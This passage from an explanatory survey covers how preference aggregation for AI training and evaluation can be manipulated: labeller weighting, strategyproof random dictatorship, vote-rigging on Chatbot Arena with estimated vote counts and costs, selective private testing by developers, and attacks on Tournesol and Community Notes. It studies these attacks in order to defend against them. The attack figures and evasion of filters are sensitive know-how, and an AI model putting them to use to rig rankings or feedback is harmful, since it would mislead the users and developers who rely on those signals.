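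Hao and Duan compare the system's squared error with that of the labeller who turns out to have been the most accurate. The gap per round may never shrink with simple averaging, but with their weights it is at most 3√(ln *N* / 2*T*) for *N* labellers and *T* rounds, which tends to zero as the rounds continue. This limit falls slowly. For 100 labellers and 100 rounds it is 0.46, whereas a system that answered 0.5 to everything would never be more than 0.25 behind the best labeller. The limit doesn't fall below 0.25 until after 330 rounds, which would take more than six years at one round a week. The method did better in simulations, where the weights of five labellers lined up with their accuracy within 100 rounds. But the labellers' preferences and the customers' verdicts were random numbers, so the simulations are little evidence of how people would behave.

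This method also lets the company change whose preferences count by choosing which customers it tests the model on. Suppose customers prefer the shorter of two answers 80 percent of the time, and two labellers honestly report 0.8 and 0.3. Their expected squared errors are 0.16 and 0.41. With α at 0.1, the second labeller's share of the total weight falls from half to about 7 percent after 100 rounds. If the company instead tests the model on customers who prefer the shorter answer only 30 percent of the time, the first labeller's share falls to about 7 percent, even though both labellers' reports are the same as before.

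A labeller can also gain influence by opening extra accounts. In a group of two, a labeller with a second account starts with two thirds of the weight, and if both accounts are accurate, both keep their influence. Hao and Duan assume a fixed list of labellers. If a platform let newcomers in later with a weight of 1, a discredited labeller could open a new account and immediately count for more than anyone else, because everybody's weight shrinks with time. In the example, even the accurate labeller's weight falls to 0.2 after 100 rounds.

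### Measuring a model by its impact

Wojtowicz and colleagues study what a trained model does for each person rather than how to estimate people's preferences. Like Kleine Buening and colleagues, they assume that a person's reward for an answer is a weighted sum of the answer's features.

For example, a chatbot might get two kinds of question equally often. On the first kind, it chooses between two answers that differ only in caution, by two units. On the second, they differ only in detail, also by two units. The chatbot's impact on each feature is how much more of that feature it delivers, on average, than it would by tossing a coin. If it always picks the more cautious answer, it delivers one unit more caution than a coin toss would on half of the questions, so its impact on caution is 0.5. If it always picks the less cautious one, the impact is −0.5. The same goes for detail.

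Impact space is the set of all impacts that some version of the model could have. Here it is a square from −0.5 to 0.5 in each direction. With more kinds of question it becomes a shape with more sides, but it stays convex, so any mixture of two possible impacts is also possible. Someone with a weight of 3 on caution and 1 on detail gets a welfare of 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 2 from a chatbot that always gives the more cautious and more detailed answer.

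This approach is mathematically convenient because welfare is a weighted sum of impacts, even though a model's internal settings affect welfare in complicated ways. Results from economics about choosing a point in a convex set therefore apply directly.

### A vote on each question

In the mechanism that Wojtowicz and colleagues call voting by issues, members say only which of two answers they prefer on each question. A rule then turns the votes into a probability that the model gives the first answer. An extra vote for an answer must never make it less likely, and a unanimous vote must make the chosen answer certain. Majority vote meets both conditions, as does a rule that gives an answer a 70 percent chance if it gets 70 percent of the votes.

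Every such rule is strategyproof. A member's welfare is the sum of what they get from each question, and their vote on one question has no effect on the others. Voting for the answer they like less can only make that answer more likely, so it can only hurt them. Members can't exaggerate, because a vote doesn't show how strongly they feel.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule this out because it assumes members can rank the possible models in any order, whereas here their rankings have to come from adding up features question by question. Some people's preferences don't add up this way. Someone who wants a chatbot to treat two political parties alike, for example, may favour a critical answer about one party only if the chatbot is also critical of the other. That person would want to know how the vote on one party was likely to go before voting on the other.

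### Random dictatorship in a single model

Random dictatorship draws one member at random for each question and follows that member's reported preference, so an answer's probability equals its share of the votes. A member's report matters only if that member is drawn, so members do best by reporting their true preferences. Members can have different chances of being drawn, but the chances must add up to one.

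A developer could build this by training a separate model for every member and picking one at random for each question. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that one model is enough, because a language model already chooses its answers partly at random. Suppose 7 of 10 members want the more cautious answer to the first kind of question. The model should then give that answer 70 percent of the time, which requires a score gap of ln(7/3), or 0.85, under the Bradley–Terry formula. Since the answers differ by two units of caution, the weight on caution should be 0.42.

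With many questions and few features, no single set of weights can match the vote shares on every question, but it doesn't have to. Every member's expected welfare is the same as under the lottery if the model delivers the same average amount of each feature. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that exactly one such model exists (leaving aside differences that never affect an answer) unless the lottery's impact lies on the edge of impact space. That happens, for example, if all 10 members want the cautious answer. The model would then have to give it every time, which requires an infinite weight, so a developer can only come close. In a revised version of the paper, Wojtowicz and colleagues add that practical limits on the size of weights can prevent an exact match.

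This weakens the objection that random dictatorship lets a stranger decide. For a chatbot that answers millions of questions, the draws average out and no one person's views prevail. Averaging is less reassuring in kidney allocation, where a patient's life could still depend on one draw. The compromise also disappears if the developer makes the model always choose the answer with the higher score. The three members who want less caution would then get their way on none of the questions instead of 30 percent.

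Pooled RLHF is close to this mechanism. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that if the training questions match those in use, the trained model has the same impact as a procedure that draws a labeller at random for each question and follows that labeller's choice. Pooled RLHF can therefore be strategyproof when labellers are perfectly consistent, but not when honest labellers sometimes choose the answer they like less, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. Suppose one of ten labellers slightly prefers an answer and would honestly choose it 60 percent of the time. She would contribute 6 percentage points to its probability. If she chose it every time, she would contribute 10, so she gains by exaggerating her preference.

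Strategyproofness reduces welfare here too, and in the worst case random dictatorship achieves almost none of the welfare that is possible. In the Pell Grant example, always mentioning the grant is worth an average of 1.2 more per student than never mentioning it. Under a majority vote, the chatbot would never mention it. Under random dictatorship, the chatbot would mention it 20 percent of the time, because 20 percent of students want to read about it, and the average gain per student would be 0.24.

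### Tests on four kinds of human choices

Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted a set of weights to each person in four datasets and calculated what different mechanisms would do for them:

| Choices about | Participants | Comparisons per person |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney patients | Survey respondents | About 400 |
| Food donations | 19 stakeholders of 412 Food Rescue | 45 |
| Trolley problems | Moral Machine visitors | 100 to 500 |
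| Chatbot answers | 2,387 people from the Community Alignment dataset | At least 20 |

They compared random dictatorship, in which everyone has an equal chance of being chosen, with pooled RLHF and the model that maximises total welfare. In the kidney and food datasets, people mostly agreed on which features were good but differed over how much they mattered. In the other two datasets, they also disagreed about which features were good. Random dictatorship, which is strategyproof, lost only a limited part of the achievable welfare. When people's choices were highly consistent, it also spread welfare more evenly than pooled RLHF or the welfare-maximising model.

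In the chatbot data, some people were worse off under all three mechanisms than they would have been with a model that chose by coin toss. The researchers therefore tried a welfare floor, which gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below it. This protected the people at the bottom but lowered average welfare, more so as the floor rose. The researchers do not claim that the floor is strategyproof, and members have a reason to exaggerate harm if reporting it gets them extra weight.

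The tests measure what is lost by using a strategyproof rule, but not how often people lie. In the August 2026 version of the paper, Wojtowicz and colleagues write that misreporting is not yet a major issue for chatbots and other current AI platforms. They expect it to become one as algorithms are used for more consequential decisions and the people affected begin to fight openly over how those algorithms behave.

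### Who is in the pool

If random dictatorship gives every account an equal chance of being chosen, a group's influence equals its share of the accounts. A person with one account among 100 has 1 percent of the influence, and adding nine more accounts raises this to 10/109, or 9.2 percent. A group with 30 of 100 accounts can reach 50 percent by adding 40 false ones.

Under majority voting on each question, by contrast, the same group of 30 gains nothing from its first 39 false accounts if it always votes together against the other 70, but with 41 it wins every dispute. Random dictatorship prevents such a sudden takeover. Although it is strategyproof, it is not false-name-proof, because even the first false account helps the group.

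An organiser can determine who has influence without false accounts, through ordinary technical decisions like the filters in the four tests. The Community Alignment dataset has more than 3,000 annotators, and the researchers dropped those with fewer than 20 responses. From the Moral Machine they kept only people with 100 to 500 responses, although the average participant in Noothigattu and colleagues' data made about 14 comparisons. Such filters are reasonable for a statistical illustration, but in a deployed system they would give occasional visitors no chance of being drawn, which would change the model's behaviour if those visitors differed from heavy users.

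The welfare floor gives members a direct reason to want others removed. Wojtowicz and colleagues measured how each person's participation affected everyone else, and found that most of the welfare others lost because of the floor was due to a small number of the people it protected. When they removed one of these people from the data, the others' welfare rose. The rest of the pool would therefore gain most by excluding the people who most need the protection.

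An and Du argue that a platform must make its sampling of participants robust against manipulation, along with its incentives and aggregation rules. Work on honest feedback has mostly focused on incentives. *Users as Annotators* (2025) observes that existing mechanisms, including those of Sun and colleagues and of Hao and Duan, typically assume a pool of contracted professionals. It proposes filtering and weighting feedback from unvetted users by quality, which could help against careless answers but doesn't settle which users should count.

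Wojtowicz and colleagues require the developer to announce each member's chance of selection in advance. If the chances depended on the reports, for instance because the developer adjusted them to raise total welfare, members could lie to improve their own chances. Announcing them in advance prevents this and lets outsiders see how much influence each group has. But the developer can still set the chances however it likes. If it expects a 30 percent minority to object to the model, it can give that minority a combined chance of 15 percent, and the minority's members will still have no reason to misreport.

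## Chatbot Arena: how many false votes move a ranking

Companies that train models by RLHF usually recruit their labellers. Chatbot Arena, a website that opened in 2023, collects the same kind of comparison from anyone who visits. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one or for a tie. The site shows the models' names only after the vote. It fits Bradley–Terry scores to all the votes and publishes a ranking of the models by score. Its operator has since renamed it, first to LMArena and then to Arena.

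*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that leading developers use platforms like Chatbot Arena to evaluate and design new models. A developer can release whichever version of a model visitors like best, and can train on the prompts and votes it receives from the site. People who have never heard of Chatbot Arena may therefore use chatbots that its voters helped to shape.

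Chatbot Arena's voters are self-selected. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes a user base that leans towards developers, and mentions a sample of 33,000 conversations with dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer. The mix also changes over time, with non-English prompts rising from 23.9 percent of the total in April 2023 to 43.5 percent in January 2025.

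### Votes on other models' battles

The site reports scores on a scale like that of chess ratings. If one model is *d* points ahead of another, it should win 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of their battles. A 100-point lead means an expected win rate of 64 percent, and a 10-point lead means 51.4 percent.

Because the scores are fitted together, a vote can help a model that took no part in the battle. Suppose R has won 60 of 100 battles against C, T has won 58 of 100 against C, and R and T have never met. R then scores 70.4 points above C and T scores 56.1 points above C, so R ranks higher. If someone adds four false votes for C over R, R's lead over C falls to 53.9 points and T overtakes R. This is the same tactic as burying, which works here because Bradley–Terry scores follow the Borda count.

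### Two estimates from January 2025

Two teams simulated attacks on copies of Chatbot Arena's past votes. Both found that a voter can often tell which model wrote an answer, even though votes are supposed to be blind.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) used about 1.7 million votes on 129 models to compare two attackers. One votes only when the model being promoted appears, while the other votes in every battle, always for the result that helps that model most. Starting from rank 92, the gains were as follows.

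| Battles the attacker enters | Places gained by voting only on the promoted model | Places gained by voting in every battle |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 | 5 |
| 20,000 | 5 | 10 |
| 50,000 | 13 | 22 |

Min and colleagues say that hundreds of new votes are enough to improve a model's rank. Their detailed results start at 5,000 votes, or about 1,000 votes for each place gained.

Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, estimated that an attacker would need up to a few thousand votes to move a model's ranking. The team included Chatbot Arena's developers and researchers at Google. They used 1,670,250 votes from 477,322 users and considered only the first kind of attacker, who recognises the chosen model 95 percent of the time and otherwise does not vote.

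| Change in rank | Votes cast | Battles entered |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

Models at the bottom are easier to move because they have fewer genuine votes. The model in last place had 2,443, while the one in fifth place had 47,703.

The two estimates differ partly because the teams count votes differently. Min and colleagues count every battle as a vote, so their figure should be compared with 206,000 rather than 3,127. If all 129 models are equally likely to be drawn, any one model appears in only 2 of every 129 battles, and an attacker who waits for it wastes the rest.

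The attackers also differ in whether they vote in every battle or wait for the model they are promoting. In Min and colleagues' own simulation, voting in every battle gained five times as many places as waiting after 5,000 battles, but less than twice as many after 50,000. But voting in every battle requires the attacker to recognise every model instead of one, and the figures in the first table assume perfect recognition. When half of the battles stayed anonymous, the gain from 20,000 votes fell from about ten places to between four and six, depending on the method. The teams also promoted different models, and a model needs fewer votes to pass others with similar scores.

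### What the defences cost

Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimate the price of an attack with a simple formula. If an attacker needs *N* actions and the site allows *m* per account, the cost is

⌈*N*/*m*⌉ × (cost of an account) + *N* × (cost of an action) + (cost of learning to recognise the model),

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. They put the last item at no more than $440. Without any defences it would be almost the whole cost, since one account could vote without limit.

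When the study appeared, the site already had bot protection, rate limits and checks for malicious users, and it discarded votes if an answer revealed the model's name. It was adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from bots. If each account were limited to, say, 100 actions, an attack that needed 206,000 battles would take 2,060 accounts, each requiring an email address, phone number or social media profile to log in. Logins are meant to make extra identities harder to obtain, whereas the theorem on false names in elections assumed that voters could obtain them without expense or effort.

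Identification requirements and rate limits also burden honest users. Huang, Nasr and colleagues warn that people may use the site differently once they have to identify themselves. They suggest setting the rate limit at the median number of queries per honest user, but this would take votes away from the more active half.

The site could also ignore repeated prompts. An attacker would then have to prepare a new prompt for every battle, at about $2.20 each, which would raise the cost of 206,000 battles to about $453,000. The actual cost may be lower, because Min and colleagues found that their method of recognising models also worked on prompts it had not been prepared for, and a developer promoting its own model has easier ways to recognise its answers.

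Another defence is a statistical test that compares each user's votes with those of typical honest users and flags anyone whose record would be very unlikely for an honest person. At the 1 percent threshold that Huang, Nasr and colleagues use, about one honest user in 100 would also be flagged. The test catches attackers who vote at random when their target model is absent, but not those who follow the public ranking in those battles. The site could detect these attackers by publishing a slightly false ranking and checking whether users' votes copy its errors. Adding more errors would catch more attackers but make the ranking less reliable for readers.

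Min and colleagues tested a filter that discards a visitor's vote against any model that the existing scores give more than a 70 percent chance of winning. Attackers who voted in every battle still raised their target model six or seven places. The filter is also unfair to honest minorities. If a quarter of visitors prefer B to A, the filter removes all of their new votes, so A appears to win every new battle.

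None of these defences changes the weight of an accepted vote, as a cap on each account's influence would. Huang, Nasr and colleagues concede that the defences cannot stop an attacker rich enough to hire many real people. In a January 2025 note in that paper, the platform's operators wrote that they knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking, though some attempts may have gone unnoticed.

### Changing the ranking with honest votes

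*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) used more than 100,000 public votes on 55 models to test three ways of raising a model's ranking, only one of which requires false votes. Each could raise a model by as much as 15 to 20 places, and all three together by up to 45.

The first honest method is to enter extra models. Suppose 60 of 100 visitors prefer B to A, and a developer wants A to win. The developer adds a model C that loses to A but often beats B. The 40 who prefer A rank the models A, C, B, and the 60 who prefer B rank them B, A, C. If visitors compare every pair equally often, A now has 140 Borda points, B has 120 and C has 40. A wins, although most visitors still prefer B and everyone has voted honestly. In the simulations, adding ten copies of a suitable model usually moved the promoted model up one to seven places, but one rose from 19th place to 4th.

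The other honest method is to choose the questions. If a model is unusually good in one language, its supporters can write all their prompts in that language and vote for whichever answer is better, without needing to know which models they are comparing.

Someone who controls the data can change the result with far fewer votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues found that removing 0.003 percent of the votes could change the model in first place. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) changed the top model in a set of 57,477 votes from the site by deleting five votes, reversing three or adding nine. An outside attacker needs many more votes because the site picks the pairs at random, whereas a person with the full records can calculate which votes affect the ranking most.

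These numbers are small because the top models were nearly tied. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues also required the new order to be statistically clear, they needed 13 times as many changes on average. A swap between two nearly equal models is little evidence of which is better, but the model in first place still gets the publicity.

The ranking from MT-bench, a smaller collection of comparisons, was harder to change. Oyarhoseini and colleagues had to delete 92 of its 3,355 votes, or 2.7 percent, to change which model ranked first. Huang, Shen and colleagues think the ranking was probably harder to change because MT-bench used expert annotators and carefully written prompts. Experts may give a more stable ranking, but their tastes may differ from those of ordinary users.

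### The Leaderboard Illusion

The site's operator decides which models to show visitors, how often to show each one and which scores to publish. Singh and colleagues audited these decisions in April 2025, using records of about 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 providers. Several of them worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and they disclosed this in the paper.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that developers could test several unreleased versions of a model under anonymous names and publish a score only for the version they released. Between January and March 2025, it counted 27 such versions from Meta, ahead of its Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google.

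Choosing the highest of many scores exaggerates a model's quality because every score includes some luck. If a developer tests 27 identical versions and chance gives their scores a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. To check this on the live site, Singh and colleagues entered the same Cohere model twice. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them.

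Arena objected that the two scores' margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. This is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who can choose to publish only the higher score benefits from that noise.

The size of the effect is harder to settle. Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain, but their paper puts it at about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena replied that these figures depend on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions vary. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. In the example with 27 versions, the 20-point error would fall to about 10 once the released model had as many new votes as test votes.

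New votes correct for luck in a version's score, but not for a developer choosing that version because it suits the site's visitors. When Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger Cohere model, the versions scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Arena sees it as a benefit that testing helps developers find their best model. That defence is fair if the site's visitors want what other users want, but otherwise a self-selected group has picked the model that everyone else gets.

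Arena's first public reply stressed that it publishes only the score of the model a developer releases. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, answered that this missed the main problem. He argued that if companies can submit dozens of models and quietly drop the low scores, the site rewards gaming and hides useful evidence about how well those companies are doing.

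The two sides also disagreed about access. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories and concluded that only some developers knew they could run several private tests at once. Arena said its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere itself since January 2025.

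How often visitors see a model affects how much data its developer receives. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in as many as 34 percent of battles, compared with at most 3.3 percent for the small company Reka. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2 percent of all the data and OpenAI 20.4 percent. Arena said it shows the best models more often, whoever built them, to make the site better for users.

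Arena also accused the paper of undercounting open models, which Arena put at 40.9 percent. Singh and colleagues give 8.9 percent for fully open-source models and 29.7 percent for models that have public weights but are not fully open source. These add up to 38.6 percent, only 2.3 percentage points below Arena's figure.

To measure how much the data helps, they trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on mixtures containing different amounts of it. They tested each copy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. For ArenaHard, another language model judged each copy's answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

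| Share of Arena data in training | Wins on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The copies improved on the kinds of requests the site's users make but not on the general test. Arena replied that the result can't be applied to the real ranking because no human judged the answers. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its results correlate closely with the site's ranking, but a correlation across existing models doesn't guarantee that a model trained on the data would win as many human votes as its ArenaHard score suggests.

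The operator can also retire models. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, though the site's code listed only 47 as retired. Retirement affected 80 percent of proprietary models and nearly 90 percent of open ones. Removing a model can change the order of the others. In a simulation with four models, where visitors gradually moved from one kind of task to another, retiring one model halfway through changed the final ranking.

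Singh and colleagues asked Arena to permanently publish every test score, cap the number of versions a developer can test at once (they suggested three), and retire open and proprietary models at equal rates. They also asked it to choose which models to show voters based on how uncertain the models' scores are, and to list every model it removes. Arena promised to mark retired models clearly and to state that every developer may test several versions. If a developer tests more than 10 at once, Arena will label the released model's score "provisional" until the model receives 2,000 new votes. It did not agree to publish the scores of versions that are never released.

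## Tournesol and Community Notes: limiting coordinated accounts

Chatbot Arena tries to keep false votes out, but it counts every vote it accepts equally. Two other public platforms combine votes in ways meant to limit the damage when false ones get in. Tournesol, run by a Swiss association, asks volunteers which YouTube videos deserve a wider audience and turns their answers into scores that a recommendation algorithm could follow. Community Notes, on the social network X, asks volunteers which explanatory notes should appear under misleading posts. Tournesol caps each voter's influence, while Community Notes looks for notes that people find helpful even though they usually disagree with each other.

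### A cap on each voter's influence

*Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian et al., 2024) reports that Tournesol's 10,000 or so active users had compared pairs of videos over 190,000 times by September 2024. There were more than 35,000 videos, so the average video appeared in only about 11 comparisons. If just one person has rated a video, that person's score is both the mean and the median.

*Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) therefore requires a guarantee that holds even when few people vote. A voting method is L-Lipschitz resilient if removing any one voter changes each score by at most a fixed amount *L*, so *F* false accounts can move a score by at most *F* × *L*. Neither the mean nor the median meets this condition for any value of *L*.

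Unlike strategyproofness, the condition also limits how far excluding voters can move a score. An organiser who removes ten people can move it by at most 10*L*. A voter who misreports can move it by at most 2*L*, because misreporting amounts to removing an honest voter and adding a dishonest one.

To meet the condition, Allouah and colleagues use the quadratically regularised median, which is the number *z* that minimises

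*z*² / (2*L*) + |*z* − x₁| + |*z* − x₂| + … + |*z* − xₙ|,

where x₁ to xₙ are the voters' reports. Without the first term, this would be the ordinary median. The first term is a penalty that pulls the score towards zero. Each voter who wants a higher score pulls *z* up with a force of 1, each voter who wants a lower one pulls it down with a force of 1, and the penalty pulls it back with a force of *z*/*L*. The score settles where these forces balance.

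Suppose *L* is 1 and four voters report −1, 0, 1 and 2. A fifth voter then joins them:

| Fifth report | Mean | Quadratically regularised median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 20.4 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 200,000.4 | 1 |

At *z* = 1, two voters pull the score up and two pull it down, and the voter who reported 1 can keep it there despite the penalty. The fifth voter moves the score by 1, the most the cap allows, and gains nothing by exaggerating further.

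The ordinary median would handle these five numbers just as well, but it fails when there are few voters or a wide gap between their numbers. If only one person votes and reports 100, the ordinary median is 100 and the regularised median is 1. In the earlier divided group (10, 10, 10, 90 and 90), removing two people at 10 moved the ordinary median to 90. With *L* set to 10, the regularised median stays at 10 after the same removal.

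The rule is related to Moulin's medians with fixed ballots. For *n* voters, it gives the median of their reports and *n* + 1 fixed ballots, spaced evenly from −*nL* to *nL*. In the example, the fixed ballots are −5, −3, −1, 1, 3 and 5, and the median of all eleven numbers is again 1. A voter with single-peaked preferences therefore can't gain by misreporting. But this rule has more fixed ballots than voters, while Moulin's efficient rules have fewer, so even a unanimous group may not get what it wants. With *L* at 1, three voters who all report 100 get a score of 3.

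### Voters with different scales

Some people give high scores to nearly everything, and others have only watched good videos. In an example from *Robust Sparse Voting*, all voters share the same view of four videos, but half score only the first three, and the other half score only the last three, using a different scale.

| | Video 1 | Video 2 | Video 3 | Video 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared view | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
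| First half's scores | −3 | −2 | 0 | – |
| Second half's scores | – | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| First half, rescaled | −0.17 | 0.17 | 0.83 | – |
| Second half, rescaled | – | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.17 |

Allouah and colleagues' method, Mehestan, gets from the raw scores to the last two rows in three steps:

1. It stretches or shrinks each voter's scores to run from 0 to 1. The first half's become 0, 0.33 and 1, and the second half's become 0, 0.67 and 1. The two halves still disagree about video 2, because it is the worst video that the second half has seen.
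2. It compares the gaps between videos that both halves have scored. Videos 2 and 3 are now 0.67 apart for everyone, so no further stretching is necessary.
3. It compares the levels. The first half's scores for the shared videos are 0.33 higher, so with enough voters the method lowers them by 0.17 and raises the second half's by 0.17.

The method then takes the regularised median for each video.

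Attackers could also exploit rescaling by distorting other voters' scales, which would change the scores of videos the attackers never rated. To limit this, Mehestan combines the evidence about each voter's scale using a mean that cuts off extreme values, with a cut-off that loosens as more voters take part. It caps a voter's effect on each such step at *L*/7, which keeps their total effect below *L*.

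With a tighter cap, more voters are needed to guarantee that Mehestan recovers a unanimous view. The proof assumes that each video has more than (8/*L*) × (*largest gap*/*smallest gap*)² voters, where the gaps are differences between videos in the shared view. In the example the gaps are 4 and 1, so with *L* at 0.1, the value Tournesol uses, each video would need more than 1,280 voters. Fewer may be enough in practice. In simulations with 150 voters, setting *L* to 0.1 reduced accuracy only slightly when everyone was honest, and removing the cap gave much worse results when malicious voters took part. Allouah and colleagues leave the strategyproofness of the whole system, including the rescaling, for future work.

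### Voting rights according to trust

A cap on each account does little against someone with 1,000 accounts, so Tournesol also uses a series of steps called Solidago to give accounts different voting rights. Users who confirm an email address from an approved domain start with a trust of 1. For example, Hoang and colleagues say the World Health Organization's domain would qualify but Proton Mail's, where anyone can open many accounts, would not.

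Everyone else needs somebody to vouch for them. A fully trusted user who vouches for one person gives that person a trust score of 0.13. If she vouches for ten people, each gets 0.05. She could vouch for fake accounts that then vouch for one another, but each step passes on at most 80 percent of the trust. All the accounts that depend on her can therefore gain at most 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 + … = 4 in total.

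Untrusted users still get a small vote because Tournesol's users asked for this. On each video, the extra weight given to accounts with too little trust can't exceed 2 plus a tenth of the trusted users' weight. If 30 fully trusted users and 10 genuine but untrusted users rate a video, the untrusted users share a weight of 5, or 0.5 each. If an attacker then adds 990 false accounts, all 1,000 untrusted accounts still share a weight of 5. Each unit of weight can move the video's score by at most 0.1, so together they can move it by at most 0.5. But the combined weight of the 10 genuine untrusted users falls from 5 to 0.05, so the attacker has removed almost all their influence without changing the list of members.

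The protection is strongest when no trusted user has rated a video, which is when an average would be most vulnerable to manipulation. Any number of untrusted accounts can then move the video's score by at most 0.2, which appears as about 20 on Tournesol's public scale from −100 to 100.

Each of these settings helps determine whose ratings count and how much. Whoever approves the email domains decides who starts with a full vote and who needs an acquaintance to vouch for them. Ratings that a user keeps private count half, because outsiders can't audit them. Hoang and colleagues offer privacy to people who risk retaliation, for instance if they recommend a video that criticises their government, so the people most at risk have half a vote. Tournesol also adjusts everyone's rating scale to match that of up to 100 users, the most active among those with a trust score of at least 0.1.

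### Agreement across camps

Community Notes began in 2021 as Birdwatch on Twitter, now X. Its pilot version displayed the notes that received the most "helpful" ratings. Mohammadi and colleagues (2026) explain that contributors tended to rate notes from their own political side as helpful, so the platform switched to a bridging algorithm, which looks for agreement between opposed groups.

Raters call a note helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The algorithm predicts the rating that rater *u* gives to note *n* as

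μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ.

Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, describe the terms as follows:

- μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful.
- *i*ᵤ is the rater's friendliness, or how generous they are compared with other raters.
- *i*ₙ is the note's helpfulness once the other terms have explained what they can.
- *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale of opinion. Their product raises the predicted rating if both are on the same side and lowers it if they are on opposite sides.

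The algorithm works out all these numbers from the ratings, without anyone stating their politics. It chooses the values that minimize the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large values. The basic rule is to publish a note if *i*ₙ is above 0.4 and *f*ₙ is between −0.5 and 0.5.

Suppose μ is 0.17, which is what Truong and colleagues found when they ran the algorithm on the real data. There are 900 raters at *f*ᵤ = 1 and 100 at *f*ᵤ = −1, all equally friendly. The large camp rates a note helpful and the small camp rates it not helpful, for an average of 0.9. Leaving out the penalty, the model has to satisfy

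0.17 + *i*ₙ + *f*ₙ = 1 and 0.17 + *i*ₙ − *f*ₙ = 0,

which gives *i*ₙ = 0.33 and *f*ₙ = 0.5. The note fails both conditions despite its average rating of 0.9. If both camps had rated it helpful, *i*ₙ would have been 0.83 and *f*ₙ zero, and the note would have appeared.

This calculation doesn't depend on the sizes of the camps, so the large camp can't make the note appear by recruiting 9,000 more supporters. It would do better to infiltrate the small camp with accounts that have a record of voting like its members. If 15 of the 100 raters there call the note helpful, *i*ₙ rises to 0.405 and *f*ₙ falls to 0.425, and the note appears.

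Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that after subtracting the effects of friendliness and camp, the algorithm still essentially averages what is left and gives every rater the same weight. They also note that it treats new raters as neutral until they have a record. A partisan's rating from a new account therefore looks impartial.

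X admits eligible accounts to Community Notes periodically and at random, according to the forum post *Community Notes by X*, so an attacker can't be sure when a particular account will get in. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) explains that new contributors start by rating notes and can write their own only after reaching a score of 5. The score goes up when their ratings match a note's final status and down when they don't. A filter also discards the ratings of anyone who agrees with the final status less than two thirds of the time. This removes careless raters, but it can also remove honest ones who often disagree with the consensus.

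### Simulated attacks

Nobody knows the true quality of real notes, so Truong and colleagues simulated notes and raters with known qualities and ran X's published code on them. Their main simulations had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.84 million ratings, with the same pattern of busy and inactive raters as the real data. They compared the notes the algorithm published with those it should have published.

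In a preliminary test with 2,000 notes and 2,000 unpolarised raters who rated every note, the algorithm missed only 1.3 percent of the helpful notes. It did much worse when each rater saw only a small share of the notes, as on X. Even in the mildest of these conditions, with honest and unpolarised raters, it failed to publish at least 30 to 40 percent of the helpful notes.

When honest raters mostly chose notes from their own side, the algorithm missed more of the helpful notes, and a larger share of the notes it published were unhelpful. When the notes were strongly polarised, almost 80 percent of those published were unhelpful. Polarisation among the raters, by contrast, lowered the share of published notes that were unhelpful, perhaps because support from opposed camps is then better evidence of quality, but it also made the system easier to attack.

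The researchers simulated two kinds of attacker. The first kind, acting without coordination, rated down every note that seemed good enough to publish. When about 12 percent of raters did this consistently, the algorithm published no helpful notes. The second kind targeted only helpful notes with a particular slant. When honest raters were unpolarised, about 20 percent of all raters had to take part to suppress every targeted note, and notes with the opposite slant were hardly affected. Between 5 and 19 percent was enough to suppress 90 percent of the targeted notes, depending on how polarised the raters were and which notes they chose to rate.

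At similar shares of attackers, nearly all the published notes on the targeted side were unhelpful. The attackers caused this only by rating helpful notes down, and the chance that a given unhelpful note would be published hardly changed. The study therefore doesn't show how many coordinated raters it would take to publish a false note.

X's filter for bad raters removed most attackers while they were few, but once uncoordinated attackers passed about 12 percent, their ratings shifted the consensus that the filter uses to judge raters. When attackers coordinated, most of the raters the filter removed were honest.

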